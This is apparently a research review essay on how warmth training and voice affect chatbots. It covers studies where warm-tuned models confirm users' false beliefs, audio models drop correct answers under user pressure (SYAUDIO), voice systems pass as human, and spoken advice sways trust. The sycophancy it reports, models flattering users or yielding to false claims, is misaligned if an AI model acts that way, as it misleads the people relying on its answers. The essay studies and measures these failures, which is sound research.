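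In the most informative check, the researchers retrained three of the models, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o, on the same conversations in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. If retraining itself or the donated conversations had caused the errors, the cold models should have got worse too. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. The comparison was less strict for GPT-4o, because the team had to train its cold version at a lower learning rate to keep it stable. The researchers acknowledge that cold and warm replies may differ in more than warmth. Answering directly could improve test scores by itself.

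Finally, the researchers put the warmth instructions in the system prompt instead of fine-tuning the models. Accuracy fell again, so the effect doesn't depend on fine-tuning, but the drops were smaller and less consistent. The largest were 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b, both when the user stated a false belief.

### Must warmth cost accuracy?

Ibrahim and colleagues didn't include a comparison model retrained on the donated conversations with ChatGPT's replies unchanged. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) did so in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, retraining three small models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families on 15,870 ShareGPT conversations.

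Retraining on the unaltered replies often lowered scores as much as retraining on warm ones, or more. The Llama model's score on TruthfulQA fell from 74% to 65% either way. Its mathematics score fell from 39% to 25% with unaltered replies but rose to 41% with warm ones. The DeepSeek model's score on TriviaQA fell from 49% to 35% with unaltered replies and to 44% with warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the declines mainly to a mismatch between long donated chats and short test questions, not to warmth.

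That is a fair objection to any study that compares a warm model only with its untrained original. But it doesn't overturn the Nature result, because the three larger models trained in a cold style on the same kind of conversation showed little or no damage. Size may explain the difference. Shi and colleagues retrained only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama was the only model in the Nature study to lose general knowledge. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations as the Nature study.

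They also did not repeat the test in which a user adds a false belief to a factual question. Their own sycophancy test was so hard that the Llama model gave the sycophantic answer 96% of the time before retraining, which left little room for an increase.

Their experiments with instructions give better evidence on whether warmth has to reduce accuracy. Instructing GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply lowered its TriviaQA score from 73% to 62%. When instructed to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts, it scored higher on TriviaQA than under any other instructions, and its mathematics score stayed within about a point of the baseline, so it could evidently be friendly without getting more facts wrong. But it gave the sycophantic answer at least 89% of the time under every set of instructions.

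Shi and colleagues also wrote 4,803 new training examples that were closer to the tests. Retraining the Llama model on these to sound warmer left its scores for mathematics, TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA within a point of the original's. But its score fell from 50% to 27% on MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. The Qwen model's score fell from 31% to 22% and the DeepSeek model's from 68% to 55%. For all three models, versions trained to match their tone to the subject scored higher than the warm versions. MASK has only 125 questions, and when the training data came from ShareGPT, the warm versions scored higher on it than versions trained on unaltered replies. Still, the drop in MASK scores is hard to reconcile with the paper's title.

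Together, the two studies suggest that a model can use warm wording and stay accurate, but that training it to be warm about everything risks reducing its accuracy. The size of the loss depends on the model and the training material.

Neither study shows what happens when a large AI company trains a model to be warm. All five models in the Nature study date from 2024, and retraining on a few thousand rewritten replies is a crude substitute for training that can reward warmth and accuracy together. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that their tests may exaggerate the danger if people rarely express a feeling, state a false belief and ask a factual question in the same message. They also argue that small companies building companion apps will probably use retraining much like theirs, and those apps are the most likely to have sad users.

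### Sycophancy in models that listen

All of these questions were typed. *Hearing is Believing* (Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SYAUDIO, a test of 4,319 multiple-choice questions for models that take sound as input. Some questions are about a recording, such as which of several piano performances is the best. Others are arithmetic problems and moral scenarios that a synthetic voice reads out.

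SYAUDIO applies four types of pressure. The user may criticise the model's answer at one of three strengths, from wondering whether there is a better option to rejecting the answer "without any room for discussion". The user may also ask whether the model is sure, or tentatively suggest a wrong answer. In the fourth type, which the researchers call mimicry, the question contains the wrong answer from the start, as when a user asks the model to analyse "the provided audio about" something that isn't in it. The main score is the share of initially correct answers that the model changes.

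| Model | Wrong suggestion, arithmetic | Wrong suggestion, recordings | Wrong answer built in, recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 46% | 55% | 66% |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 34% | 13% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 3% | 12% | 47% |
| GPT-4o-mini Audio | 1% | 16% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 9% | 46% |

The three strongest models hardly gave way to users on arithmetic, where a model can redo the sum. They gave way more often on questions about recordings, and all five models did so about half the time or more when the question assumed the wrong answer. Some of that may be reasonable trust, since people are usually right when they describe their own recordings. But in 14 of 18 combinations of model, question set and pressure type, more than 60% of the changed answers matched the user's suggestion.

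Yao and colleagues found that speech made models easier to mislead. They tested three families of model on arithmetic and moral questions. When both the question and the pressure were typed, the models abandoned 14% of their correct answers. They abandoned about 18% when one of the two was spoken and 42% when both were. Gemini's rate rose from 4% to 21%, and the GPT-4o-mini family's from 4% to 24%. But the share of wrong answers the models corrected after a valid hint fell from 31% to 23%, so speech didn't make them more open to correction in general.

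This result is worrying for voice chatbots, but the evidence is weak. The percentages for Qwen2-Audio with spoken pressure correspond to only about 30 to 60 questions in each set. If a model processes spoken questions less accurately than written ones, it may also be more uncertain of its answers and so change them more easily, without being any more sycophantic.

In SYAUDIO, the pressure on the models came from the words. The researchers didn't compare angry and gentle deliveries of the same objection, and they leave assertive tone to future work. The only element of prosody they varied was pace. When the voice applied the pressure at half speed, the share of correct answers that the two models in this test changed fell by 4.8 points on average. At one and a half times the normal speed, it rose by 1.7 points. Background noise from a café or a forest had no consistent effect. When three human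 speakers recorded 100 of the arithmetic questions, the results were close to those with the synthetic voice.

The team also tried to reduce the problem. Adding a sentence that told the model to be cautious about the user's opinion helped somewhat, but mimicry stayed high. Fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, in which a model rejected misleading feedback and accepted valid corrections, worked better. It reduced the share of correct answers that Qwen2-Audio abandoned after a wrong suggestion about a recording from 55% to 35%. Two other models improved in all 48 comparisons, by 3.8 points on average, and the three models' accuracy before any pressure fell by less than a point on average. A third method, which shifts the model's internal activity as it answers, reduced Qwen2-Audio's 55% to 14%. But it has to run every question both with and without the pressure to determine which direction to shift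 the activity, so it is a research tool for now.

### Can the user's tone of voice change the answer?

A sad sentence made warm models less accurate. Neutral words spoken in a sad voice might have the same effect, and a few studies have tested whether emotion in the voice affects a model's behaviour.

Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, gave four commercial voice systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba the same opening words in different tones. One caller told an emergency dispatcher that nothing was wrong, either calmly or in tears. Another authorised a bank transfer of $8,400 in a calm or a frightened voice, and a third agreed to volunteer, sincerely or sarcastically. In 119 of 120 runs the systems did what the words called for. Three of the four could identify the caller's distress, fear or sarcasm when the researchers asked them directly,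 so most could detect the emotion but did not act on it.

Results were less uniform in a larger test. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) tested 28 systems on 183 scenarios in which the words stayed the same but the sound changed. In one, a caller offers to pay forty dollars towards a debt, and the right response depends on whether they are sobbing. The test could compare speech with a transcript for 23 of the systems, and 11 of those acted on the sound more than a words-only system would. When the four leading systems detected alarm, such as panic or gasping, they followed the words instead of the sound in only 6% of cases. For quieter states, including resignation, confusion and tears over a debt, they followed the words in 52%. Quiet sadness in a voice may therefore influence a chatbot less than the same sadness put into words.

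Two other studies found that a speaker's emotion alone can change a model's replies, though not in a simple pattern. In *RoleBreak* (2026), happy, angry and sad versions of the same speech changed a role-playing model's scores for interaction, staying in character and safety by about 4 to 6 points. In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025), models gave unsafe replies to identical harmful requests more often when the speaker expressed certain emotions, and moderate emotion was often riskier than strong emotion.

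None of these four studies measured whether a sad voice makes a model more likely to confirm a false belief. An experimenter could record the driver saying "He's signed a note, so I can't lose it" once flatly and once close to tears, then count how often a warm model corrects the belief in each version.

### GPT-Live's emotional-reliance scores

OpenAI tested GPT-Live on several safety topics before release. Of these, emotional reliance on AI is the closest to this subject. Scores run up to 1, and higher is better.

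| Prompts | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live-1 | Advanced Voice Mode mini | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From real users | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Synthetic | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

GPT-Live-1 did slightly worse than its predecessor with real users' prompts (0.82, down from 0.88) and much better with synthetic ones. The decline is not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. The system card omits the number of prompts tested, so readers can't tell how large a real decline the test could have missed.

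OpenAI wrote the synthetic prompts from its own safety policies and turned them into speech, so each one presents a fairly clear case of a known risk. The real prompts came from users who had agreed to share their recordings. Those conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and some users keep trying to steer the model towards a bad reply. OpenAI says that good results on the synthetic set may not carry over to real use. For example, a model can learn to recognise an obvious plea never to leave but still respond badly to a lonely person who has sent it dozens of friendly messages.

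OpenAI also chose the real prompts from cases where Advanced Voice Mode had not responded ideally, which should have favoured the newer model. GPT-Live-1 did improve on self-harm, from 0.89 to 0.96, and on illicit behaviour, from 0.74 to 0.97. It is therefore a little disappointing that it made no gain on emotional reliance, even if the fall was chance. OpenAI made both sets deliberately difficult, so neither reflects how often such problems occur in ordinary use.

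The card includes no score for sycophancy, and the emotional-reliance score can't substitute for one. A chatbot could discourage a lonely user from depending on it and still tell the driver that the note secures the money. The emotional-reliance score is also based on the model's replies, so it doesn't measure whether users became dependent.

For the real prompts, OpenAI transcribed the user's audio, then generated the model's reply and graded it. This order suggests that the model worked from the transcript, in which case its input didn't include a trembling voice or a long silence before an answer. If the graders read the reply as text, they couldn't tell whether GPT-Live said "I'm always here for you" briskly or tenderly, or whether it had murmured "yeah" while the user was still talking. The synthetic test used spoken prompts, but OpenAI doesn't say in the card whether anyone listened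 to the replies.

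## Experiments on whether a voice makes a chatbot seem like a person

A human-sounding voice could lead people to believe they are talking to a human being, as may well happen when someone phones a restaurant and reaches an AI agent. It could also bring out the manners and feelings they would have with a person, even when they know they are talking to a program. Only this second effect is possible for someone who has just opened ChatGPT. Experiments on people who know they are using a machine go back to the early 1990s, long before machines could hold a conversation.

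### Being polite to a computer

Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, and his colleagues took well-known findings about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer, and checked whether the findings still held. By 1996 they had concluded that the social rules of human interaction also apply to computers, an idea they called "computers are social actors".

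One of their experiments used a rule of etiquette. If a teacher asks you how the lesson went, you will probably give a kinder answer than if somebody else asks. Nass's team had people work with a computer that spoke aloud and showed only answer buttons on its screen. It tutored them, tested them, and then evaluated their performance and praised its own. The participants then rated the computer by answering 21 questions on ten-point scales. A third of the participants answered on the same computer, a third on a computer across the room, and a third on paper.

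People who answered on the same computer gave it significantly better marks than the other two groups did. The researchers had chosen experienced computer users because they would not think it reasonable to be polite to a machine, and these users firmly denied having been polite.

A follow-up with text-only computers found the same pattern, so the voice wasn't essential to these social responses. In another experiment, though, people rated a tutoring computer as more informative about love and relationships when it had a female voice, and as better at technical subjects when it had a male voice.

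These findings don't show that people treat computers just as they treat each other. The politeness experiment had no group that rated a human tutor, so we can't tell whether people were as polite to the computer as they would be to a teacher or much less polite. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) reviewed these findings and asked how interacting with machines compares with ordinary social life.

### Mindless habit or sensible use?

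In 2000, Nass and Moon attributed the results to mindless habit. They argued that a few cues, such as words or a voice, trigger routines that people have practised all their lives, and that people follow them without considering whether they suit a machine. They rejected the explanations that people sincerely believed the computer had human traits or that they were responding socially on purpose.

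The participants' denials are evidence against sincere anthropomorphism. They are weaker evidence against deliberate politeness, since someone who had been kind to a computer on purpose might be embarrassed to admit it. Cultural differences support the habit explanation better. Americans gave more help to a computer that had helped them than to a different one. Japanese participants also returned the favour to a second computer, but only if it was the same brand as the first. If people were following habits learned from other people, we would expect them to apply their own culture's manners to computers.

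Some of the other evidence fits the theory less well. Nass and Moon described an experiment in which people thought a television set labelled a specialist had better content than one labelled a generalist. This shows people judging thoughtlessly, but hardly shows them treating a television as a person. They may have let the label influence their opinion of quality, and the same could be true of some responses to computers.

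In a 2010 experiment, E.-J. Lee found that people liked a computer more when it flattered them, but also became more suspicious of its claims. The suspicion disappeared when they had to do a second task at the same time. If discounting flattery takes attention, people who talk to a chatbot while driving or cooking may be less able to do it.

Other researchers think people have learned separate manners for machines. Someone who says "could you please find me a cheaper one" to a chatbot may just find ordinary speech the easiest way to operate a program designed for it. This plausibly explains much everyday politeness, but not the ratings in Nass's experiment, where being kind didn't get anyone better service.

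When researchers repeated early experiments about 30 years later, people no longer treated desktop computers socially in the way they had in the 1990s. A plausible reason is that people have become used to desktop computers and stopped applying human rules to them.

This failure may not apply to voice chatbots, which offer many more human cues. Nass suspected that social responses come from language, voice, a face, signs of emotion, interactivity, attention to the user, unpredictability and doing jobs that people usually do. He expected machines with more of these cues to draw stronger responses. GPT-Live arguably has all of them except a face. But if people got used to desktop computers, they might also get used to lifelike voices, so an experiment in the first months after a launch could overstate the lasting effect.

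### The same words, heard and read

In four experiments published in 2016, the psychologists Juliana Schroeder and Nicholas Epley had people either hear or read the same words and judge whether a human or a computer had created them.

People were more likely to think words came from a human when they heard them than when they read them. Turning a person's speech into text made more people think a computer had produced it, and having a person read a computer-generated script aloud made more people think a human had written it. Watching someone perform a script in a subtitled video without hearing the voice made participants no more likely to infer a human author than reading the text alone.

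In the last experiment, Schroeder and Epley removed the natural variation in pace and intonation from the speech, and its advantage over text disappeared. The listeners were therefore responding to prosody, not merely to hearing a voice. Because the experiment flattened pace and intonation together, it can't show which mattered more, or isolate the effect of pauses, which change along with pace.

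If this carries over to chatbots, a stilted synthetic voice should seem hardly more human than text, while a lively one should seem much more human. ChatGPT's move from its original text-to-speech voice to the later designs would then do more to make it seem human than its earlier move from text to speech.

There are two reasons to be cautious about applying these results to chatbots. First, humans read the computer-generated scripts aloud, so listeners heard real signs of a mind and were wrong only about who had written the words. With a chatbot, the voice is artificial too. Second, participants had to guess where the words came from, whereas ChatGPT users already know. A user could answer "computer" every time and still hear warmth and thought in GPT-Live's voice.

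### Can listeners pick out a synthetic voice?

Synthetic voices can now sound as real as recordings of people, at least for one sentence at a time. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) used ElevenLabs software to clone the voices of 40 people from about four minutes of speech each. Fifty British listeners rated the clones as sounding just as real as the human voices, then had difficulty sorting the voices into human and AI-generated.

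The researchers also looked for "hyperrealism", an effect in which people judge AI-generated faces to be human more often than photographs of real people. They didn't find it in voices. However, they had removed breaths, clicks, stutters and hesitations from every recording, human and synthetic. This made the comparison of voice quality fair, but it also removed some of the sounds that might have identified the humans. The data date from October 2024, so newer software may do better.

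In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026), 47 native English speakers from the United States listened to 20 clips and marked any part that sounded artificial. They could replay each clip as often as they liked. Each clip was more than ten seconds long and had some background noise added. Five clips were human, five were fully synthetic, and ten mixed a real voice with synthetic sections. The researchers divided the clips into slices of a fifth of a second and counted how many the listeners had marked.

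| Kind of speech | Share marked as artificial |
|---|---|
| Fully human clips | 3.6% |
| Fully synthetic clips | 8.3% |
| Human parts of mixed clips | 11.4% |
| Synthetic parts of mixed clips | 29.3% |

A listener who flagged one odd word in a fully synthetic clip had noticed something wrong, but that word might cover only a few slices, so the 8.3% doesn't mean that such clips passed as human more than nine times in ten. When the researchers pooled the markings, they classified all five of these clips as partly synthetic. Erscoi and Kinnunen describe detection as below chance, but a 50% benchmark makes little sense here, because listeners had to add marks themselves and could leave a clip blank.

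Listeners also rated the fully synthetic clips lowest on quality, answering questions such as whether the voice sounded mechanical or expressive. Many people apparently heard a difference without concluding that the whole voice was artificial. They marked synthetic speech more than three times as often when they could compare it with the real voice beside it, which chatbot users can rarely do.

People can also like a synthetic voice better than a human one. In a benchmark reported by eCommerceNews, 300 people compared clips based on real interviews. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Voice scored 1101 on the Elo scale, compared with 1045 for the human recordings. On the usual version of that scale, listeners would choose Gemini over the human recordings about 58% of the time. Gemini also came first for naturalness. But the test measured preference, and someone can prefer a polished voice to a real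 interviewee's while knowing that it is synthetic.

### Judging a spoken conversation

A machine can reveal itself in more ways in a conversation than in a single sentence, because it has to answer sensibly, at the right moment and in a suitable tone. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, tested nine speech systems from 2025, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They recorded 28 volunteers talking to the systems in English or Chinese, usually for 20 to 60 seconds.

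To give the systems a good chance of passing as human, the team told some to play a human role, such as the speaker's mother discussing exam results, and discarded recordings in which a system revealed what it was. They also recorded people talking to each other and used text-to-speech programs to voice complete two-person scripts. In an online game, 397 people then listened to the recordings and made 2,968 judgements about whether the second speaker was human.

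Players judged the real people to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. For the nine systems, the rate ranged from 7% to 31%. For the voiced scripts, which were also synthetic speech, it was about 36%, so poor voice quality can't be the whole reason the live systems did so badly. What the systems said and how they handled the conversation must have mattered too.

Players who knew AI well correctly told humans from machines 79% of the time, compared with 64% for those who knew it least. Li and colleagues trained a program to recognise 18 features of human conversation, and it was right 96% of the time, compared with 73% for the players overall. The recordings therefore contained reliable differences that many players missed.

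Text chatbots had already done much better. According to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, GPT-4.5 passed as human 73% of the time in typed chats when researchers told it to adopt a persona. Without a persona, the models did far worse. The 73% isn't directly comparable with Li's rate, because the San Diego judges chose between a human and a machine, while Li's players judged one speaker at a time. Still, a chatbot evidently doesn't need a voice to pass for a person, and an imperfect voice may hurt its chances. Schroeder and Epley's results fit this, since the voices that made words seem human were those of real people speaking naturally.

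### A live call with a machine that can interrupt

Li's players only listened to other people's conversations, and the systems predated GPT-Live. A more recent test used live video calls. On October 1, 2026, the AI video company Tavus announced that 48% of people who had a one-minute call with its Griffin model, without knowing what it was, believed they had talked to a real person. *首次通过“视频图灵测试”，新AI模型在视频对话中的表现几可乱真* (张, 2026) reports that the tested version was Griffin-Lite and that the figure represents 26 of 54 people. Tavus's previous system scored 2.4% in the same kind of test.

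Griffin-Lite is full-duplex, like GPT-Live, but it also has a face, gestures and a new way of generating video, all of which could have contributed to the increase. With only 54 people in the sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 61%.

Tavus calls this the first pass of a "video Turing test". That depends on what counts as passing. If real people pass as human a share *h* of the time and a machine does so a share *m* of the time, a judge who meets equal numbers of each will be right a share

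(*h* + 1 − *m*) / 2

of the time. Judges are reduced to guessing only when *m* equals *h*, not when *m* reaches 50%. Tavus's announcement gives no rate for real people. If it were the 87% that Li and colleagues found for English speakers, judges who met both humans and Griffin-Lite would still be right about 70% of the time. For the best system in Li's test, they would be right 78% of the time.

The result is still impressive, since fooling half the people who answer would be more than enough for a scam caller. Tavus has let only a small group of trusted testers use the model because people can so easily mistake it for a human, according to 张's report.

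### Which sounds make the difference

Li and colleagues also had people score the recordings on the 18 features. The systems came close to humans on logical coherence, remembering what the speaker had said, and pronunciation. But their rhythm and intonation were too regular, they stressed the wrong words or none, and they seldom used fillers such as "um" or made breathing noises. Their voices also conveyed less emotion than their words did.

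The systems were also too agreeable to seem human. They affirmed, apologised and thanked people more than a human would. When a speaker mentioned planning five days in Korea, a typical reply was "That's absolutely amazing—fantastic choice!" This suggests that sycophancy can make a chatbot seem less human, so a developer who wanted one to pass for a person might have to make it disagree more often.

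These scores show which features the systems lacked, but not what adding one would do. A machine that said "um" in the wrong places might sound worse. Schroeder and Epley came closest to isolating a single feature when they flattened the prosody. Lavan and colleagues removed hesitations and breaths from all their recordings, so they couldn't compare voices with and without them.

Li and colleagues also evened out the gaps between speakers, which stopped listeners from identifying a machine by a slow internet connection. They left out many human conversations that contained interruptions, because the systems couldn't yet imitate them. The test therefore provides little evidence about quick replies, interruptions and backchannels, which are GPT-Live's main improvements. Response delay may still matter a lot. 张 reports that on a benchmark from the chipmaker Nvidia, the biggest remaining difference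 between Griffin-Lite and real people was its slower response.

The effects of laughter and "mhmm" are similarly uncertain. Such sounds might make a chatbot seem attentive if they come at the right moment, but might otherwise reveal that it isn't following. Researchers could test whether they make a speaker seem human by playing people the same conversation with the sounds intact, removed or shifted by a second.

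### Knowing it is a machine

The evidence gives little reason to think that a voice makes people who open a chatbot app forget they are talking to a machine. The listening tests all had people guess whether a voice was human, so the results matter most for phone calls, scams and recordings, where listeners may not know that a machine is speaking.

The idea that people respond socially to a voice they know to be artificial has better support, though much of it is old. In *Disclosure by Design* (2026), a paper led by the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues reviewed research on how people perceive conversational AI. They concluded that synthetic speech gives a stronger sense of personhood than text, even when users know the system is artificial. They attribute this to intonation, accent and emotional inflection, which listeners automatically process as signs of identity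 and intent. But they also see clear gaps in research on how people experience full-duplex voices.

Repeating Nass's politeness experiment with GPT-Live could help fill those gaps. After a call, a third of the callers would tell the same voice how useful the call had been, a third would tell a different voice, and a third would answer on paper. Higher ratings from the first group would suggest that people were polite to something they knew was a program. Other callers could hear the same words in a flat voice that speaks only after they finish. If they were just as polite, the lifelike voice would not be the cause.

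## Experiments on whether a voice changes trust, beliefs and decisions

People who know that ChatGPT is a program may still find it easier to believe when it speaks. Researchers test this by giving people the same words in speech and in writing, or in two different voices, and comparing their reactions. An experiment can show overreliance only if some of the advice is wrong and people can act on it. Most experiments don't meet both conditions, because they collect only ratings or use advice that is neither right nor wrong, such as which beer to buy.

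### The same answers, read or heard

Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, had 2,165 American adults ask what looked like a chatbot 20 set questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone got the same prewritten answers. About half only read them on a screen, while the rest also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud.

People who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate. But they found the system no more trustworthy overall, were just as likely to say they would check an answer elsewhere, and thought a wrong answer would be just as risky. Trust evidently has several parts, and a voice can change one without changing the others.

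The voice also made the system seem slightly more human, by less than one point on a scale that runs to 25. People who saw the system as more human tended to trust it more, but the voice produced no detectable increase in overall trustworthiness. The experiment therefore does not show that a voice raises trust by making a chatbot seem human.

The researchers also varied one phrase, so that some answers began "Here's what I found" and others "Here's what the system found". Saying "I" had no overall effect, but it made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky, and answers about careers seem less accurate and riskier. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" sounds like an expert in answers about medicine but like someone's opinion in answers about careers. They also suspect that people ignored the opening after seeing it many times, so this was a weak test of a chatbot that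 talks about itself throughout a conversation.

*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 1,530 adults, compared four generations, aged 18 to 78. According to a summary by Google Research, adding speech made the system seem more human and its answers seem more accurate in every generation, and the word "I" again had no general effect. The rise in accuracy ratings therefore looks dependable, but it doesn't show whether listeners were misled, because the 2024 experiment did not compare true answers with false ones.

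Gaiser and Utz (2024), in *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, compared spoken and written answers in two experiments, each with about 400 people in Germany. Participants received six answers, three true and three containing false information, such as advice to feed a wolf if you meet one. Half read the answers as search-engine results, and half heard Amazon's Alexa voice speak the same words. All participants then rated how authentic, believable and accurate each answer was, on a scale from 1 to 7.

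| | Read | Heard |
|---|---|---|
| True answers, experiment 1 | 5.79 | 5.79 |
| False answers, experiment 1 | 5.16 | 5.48 |
| True answers, experiment 2 | 5.84 | 5.94 |
| False answers, experiment 2 | 5.24 | 5.56 |

Hearing answers instead of reading them raised ratings of false answers by 0.32 points in both experiments, but had little or no effect on ratings of true ones. In the first experiment, readers rated true answers 0.63 points above false ones, while listeners rated them only 0.31 points above. In the second, the gap was 0.60 for readers and 0.38 for listeners. This is the best evidence that speech can distort judgement, because it mainly increased trust in false answers.

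The difference between listeners and readers was small, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, and readers also showed little scepticism, rating the false answers above 5 out of 7. Participants did not have to act on any of the answers. The researchers also told them that the answers came from either a smart speaker or a search engine, so some of the difference may reflect what people expect of those products rather than the effect of hearing an answer.

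Gaiser and Utz also varied the source named in each answer. In both experiments, listeners found answers with no source as credible as those from a reputable organisation. Readers rated unsourced answers as less credible in the first experiment but not in the second, so it is unclear whether reading makes people more alert to a missing source. The listeners' result is more worrying for voice chatbots, since spoken answers often leave sources out.

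### Cheerful voices, calm voices and well-placed stress

In *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents*, Voorveld and colleagues (2025) had 212 people interact with an agent that recommended a camera. The agent used text, a standard synthetic voice, or a voice whose prosody fitted what the user already knew, so the study could compare kinds of voice as well as speech with text. People normally stress the part of a sentence that is new to the listener, but synthetic voices often get this wrong. For example, a person asked which camera is lightest would stress the camera's name in the answer, but would stress "lightest" if asked what is good about that camera.

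The agent with well-placed vocal stress gave people a better opinion of the camera's brand than the text agent did. The researchers attribute this to the voice seeming more human and the advice more personal. In their abstract, they report no such advantage for the standard voice. This fits Schroeder and Epley's finding that speech without natural intonation seems no more human than text.

Gausen and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that synthetic speech adapted to what a user says is more persuasive than equivalent text. That reading is reasonable if it is limited to adapted speech. The size of the effect is harder to judge. If the researchers divided the 212 people evenly among three groups, a simple difference between two groups had to be at least about a third of a standard deviation to reach statistical significance. The experiment also measured opinions of a brand, and no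 choice of camera was wrong, so it can't show that a lifelike voice leads people into mistakes.

Experiments on vocal tone provide weaker evidence that a cheerful voice increases trust. In *Building Trust Through Voice*, Pias, Freel and colleagues (2024) asked 335 people to imagine checking product reviews with a voice assistant. Each participant heard one type of synthetic voice, in clips of 12 to 17 seconds, then rated the voice's attractiveness and their trust in the assistant. Participants found positive and neutral tones more attractive than negative ones, and those who found the voice more attractive trusted the assistant more.

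The team paired cheerful voices only with favourable reviews and gloomy (sad or frustrated) voices only with unfavourable ones, so comparing the two also compares praise with criticism. Comparisons with the neutral voice are fairer because the team used it for both kinds of review. Listeners found the cheerful voice no more attractive than the neutral one. They trusted unfavourable reviews more in a neutral voice than in a gloomy one. Some participants said a calm voice sounded factual or unbiased. *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness* (Pias, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used the same experiment to study persuasion. The team later summarised the result as showing that some users found calm and positive tones more persuasive.

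Earlier research had already linked voices to trust. Cohn and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a recorded human voice. The car also had a name, Iris, so the voice may not account for all of the added trust. They also describe a 2018 experiment by Torre and colleagues in which people invested real or notional money with a system that spoke in different British accents. People invested more when it had a standard southern accent than when it had a regional one, but only if it was giving them good returns. This suggests that a favoured accent stops increasing trust once people see bad results.

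The effect of a voice can also depend on what it says. In large experiments on political persuasion with AI-generated voices, *The Sound of Persuasion* found no overall difference between male and female voices, but female voices were less persuasive when they expressed views that conflicted with gender stereotypes.

### Do people follow spoken advice more often?

Some experiments record choices instead of ratings. In *Recommendation Modality Affects Choice* (Mariadassou, Bechler and Levav, 2019), 396 people chose among three products, one of which was recommended. They picked the recommended product more often when they heard the recommendation than when they read it, whether the voice was human or automated. In another experiment, 778 people chose between two word games and then had to complete the one they picked. They also followed spoken recommendations more often than written ones.

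In *Effective Recommendations Are Better Heard Than Seen* (Reese, 2023), a journalist's article on the later work, Mariadassou described the effect as small but consistent. The messages were short, and people chose soon after hearing them. Levav, one of the researchers, doubts that the influence would last once the advice was no longer fresh. A driver who hears a chatbot endorse a loan but signs the papers days later may not be affected in the same way.

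These experiments show more reliance but not overreliance, since following the advice was not a mistake in either word game. They also cast doubt on the idea that spoken advice works by seeming human. In an experiment with 724 people, participants followed spoken recommendations more than handwritten ones, even though they thought the handwritten ones came from a more human source.

Spoken information may also influence people without seeming more credible. Mariadassou and colleagues had 592 people either read or listen to news headlines about bad events in various places. Listeners found those places less appealing as travel destinations than readers did, but they believed the headlines no more strongly.

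However, speech does not always make people more compliant. In *When a Voice Guides Our Choice*, the marketing researcher Kurt Munz describes an experiment on reordering snack bars (Munz). The usual product had run out, and the shop offered a substitute with larger bars, better nutrition and higher customer ratings. Most people who read the offer accepted it, but those who heard it were significantly less likely to. Listeners apparently had trouble keeping both products in mind long enough to see that the substitute was better. It helped to state the comparison outright, as in "10 more grams of protein".

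*Not-so Easy Listening*, a report of fifteen voice-shopping experiments, found that listeners chose recommended items more often than readers did but also put off choosing more often. Both reactions make sense for someone who is struggling to compare the options and can either follow the recommendation or wait. Speech could therefore sometimes lead people to accept a bad recommendation or reject a good one.

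### The voice or the vanishing words?

One explanation all this suggests is that listeners can't go back over a sentence, which has little to do with how human the voice sounds. Utz notes that rereading makes inconsistencies easier to find. She also suggests that listeners behave as they would in conversation, assuming that what they hear is true and not asking for a source.

To test whether it matters that spoken words disappear, Mariadassou and colleagues showed people a written recommendation in which each word vanished soon after it appeared. According to Reese, people were as likely to follow this text as a spoken recommendation. The researchers think that disappearing information creates a sense of urgency. The advantage of speech may therefore have little to do with the voice itself, at least for short product recommendations.

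In a psychology experiment, people also missed more errors when listening than when reading. Geipel and Keysar (2022), in *Listening Speaks to Our Intuition While Reading Promotes Analytic Thought*, gave 89 people trivia questions, some of which contained a false premise. One asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although in the Bible it was Noah. Participants knew that some questions might be faulty and could press a button marked "Wrong". They caught 53% of the false premises when reading and 43% when listening. They answered about 80% of the ordinary questions correctly either way.

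In a laboratory experiment with 353 people, those who read riddles with a tempting wrong answer solved 35% of them, and those who heard them solved 25%. Both groups solved nearly 90% of the control riddles. Geipel and Keysar conclude that listening encourages people to go with their first intuition. They argue that if listeners had just forgotten parts of the question, they would also have done worse on the control items. This argument is less convincing for the riddles, because the control riddles were so easy that a modest burden on memory might not have lowered scores.

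Geipel and Keysar tested the role of rereading more directly by showing some readers each riddle phrase by phrase, with no way to go back. They describe the effect of listening as robust across all five of their experiments, so the inability to reread probably isn't the whole cause. But the voices in the trivia and riddle experiments belonged to people reading in a neutral tone, so the results concern speech in general, not a chatbot's lifelike manner.

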